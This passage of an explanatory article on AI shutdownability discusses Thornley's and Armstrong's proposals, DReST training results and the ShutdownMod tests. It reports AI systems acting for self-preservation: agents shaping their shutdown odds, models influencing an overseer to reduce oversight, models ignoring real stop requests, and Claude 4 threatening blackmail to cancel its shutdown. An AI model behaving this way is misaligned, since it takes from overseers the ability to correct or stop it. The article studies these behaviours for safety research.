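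Without the robot, the average over all late-shutdown cases is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = 2.5. With the robot, it is (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3. The robot raises this average by adding more lucky tosses to the late-shutdown cases, so the agent builds it. Armstrong's version seems to avoid this problem. Thornley thinks such plans would be rare, because making them takes resources and because the agent wouldn't resist if it waited until after the toss.

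Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal, so that a robot will still avoid being hit by a car. But a robot that tries to avoid breakdowns would presumably also try to avoid a power cut. If the signal failed and people had to cut the power, the theorem would not rule out the robot resisting them.

### Training agents to vary their lifespan

To train a POST agent, researchers have to reward it for choosing at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used a reward called DReST, which Thornley and others had previously tested only on simple agents in a single grid. The agent collects coins until an automatic shutdown, and can press a button to delay it. It plays the same grid 32 times in a row without being able to remember how long its earlier lives were. The reward for a coin is

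λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the longer life in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the shorter life multiplies it by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as it can in either case. Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring longer lives just because they have more coins.

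Cullen and colleagues trained small neural networks with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The baseline agents got the value of each coin as their reward. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 new ones with larger coin values.

Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spread its choices between lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 if it split its choices evenly between two. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at the length it chose that the agent collected.

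| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama, ordinary reward | 1.000 | 0 |
| Llama, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The small networks trained with DReST were more useful than the baseline, by 11% with PPO and about 17% with A2C. The baseline agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting. The repeated runs didn't slow the small networks down much, but the language model took considerably longer than its baseline to reach full usefulness.

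This measure of usefulness favours DReST because it doesn't penalise an agent that chooses a short life for the coins it could have collected in a longer one. In one grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life or a coin worth 4 in a long one. A baseline agent that always delays shutdown gets 4, while a perfect DReST agent gets 3 on average. Thorstad objects to this kind of loss. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in the real world, where agents choose between gambles instead of fixed lengths, but Cullen and colleagues haven't tested this yet.

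The most relevant test gave the language model a chance to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer led to a higher expected reward but less oversight, while not influencing them was better for each length of life. The baseline model influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 cases and the DReST model in 47%.

This is a large drop, but Thornley's theorem predicts a rate of 0% for a POST agent that meets his other conditions, because such an agent would always leave the overseer alone. A rate of 47% is about what one would expect from a model that had learned to pick at random between a short option and a long one, whatever the odds. The experiments show that DReST can train agents to choose at random between lengths, and that this carries over to new grids and prompts, but they don't yet show that it leads agents to ignore the odds of shutdown.

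### Do current language models avoid shutdown?

Most language models have had no such training. Thorstad has reservations about the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues because the instructions were unclear, the experiments used a single task, and the models had no opportunity to do serious harm.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) covered many more situations. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then observed what a model did next. They tested seven recent models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, totaling 63,000 tests. Since refusing a fake request would be sensible, a model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator.

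The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on recordings of real developers' conversations. On Terminal-Bench, Biyani and colleagues also ran some tests with no way to check a signature, and others where they hid a fake shutdown request in a file the model was reading.

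| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, models that rarely ignored a real stop request were often easy to stop with a fake one. Fable 5 ignored 23% of real requests without the check and 0% with it, which suggests that its refusals came from doubt about whether the requests were real, not from a general tendency to keep going.

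Doubt doesn't explain every case, since 61% of the noncompliant responses in the developers' conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was real. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and had to stop, Kimi K3 decided to work faster. But in 18.5% of the failures in these conversations, the model agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing, which looks more like confusion than resistance. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives don't establish its motives.

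These tests measure obedience, not indifference. They record what a model does after it receives a request, while Armstrong's correction concerns what an AI does beforehand to make the request more or less likely. A model could comply every time and still prefer to avoid such requests, for example by hiding its mistakes. An indifferent model could fail the test if its goals gave it no reason to stop.

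Thorstad describes a more relevant experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A model indifferent to the shutdown would have had no reason to do this, so the result is evidence against indifference in that setting. The result doesn't show whether the model had a lasting preference for staying on or was acting out a story that seemed to call for blackmail.

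Armstrong's theorem suggests a more direct test. An indifferent agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of the event, so researchers could vary the chance of shutdown that a model expects and let it change that chance by giving up a little of something it values. If it made that trade, or if its other choices changed with the odds, it wouldn't be indifferent in that setting. If neither happened, the model might have a utility function that balances the two outcomes, incomplete preferences like those Thornley describes, or just a habit of not touching off-switches. These could lead to different behaviour in untested situations.
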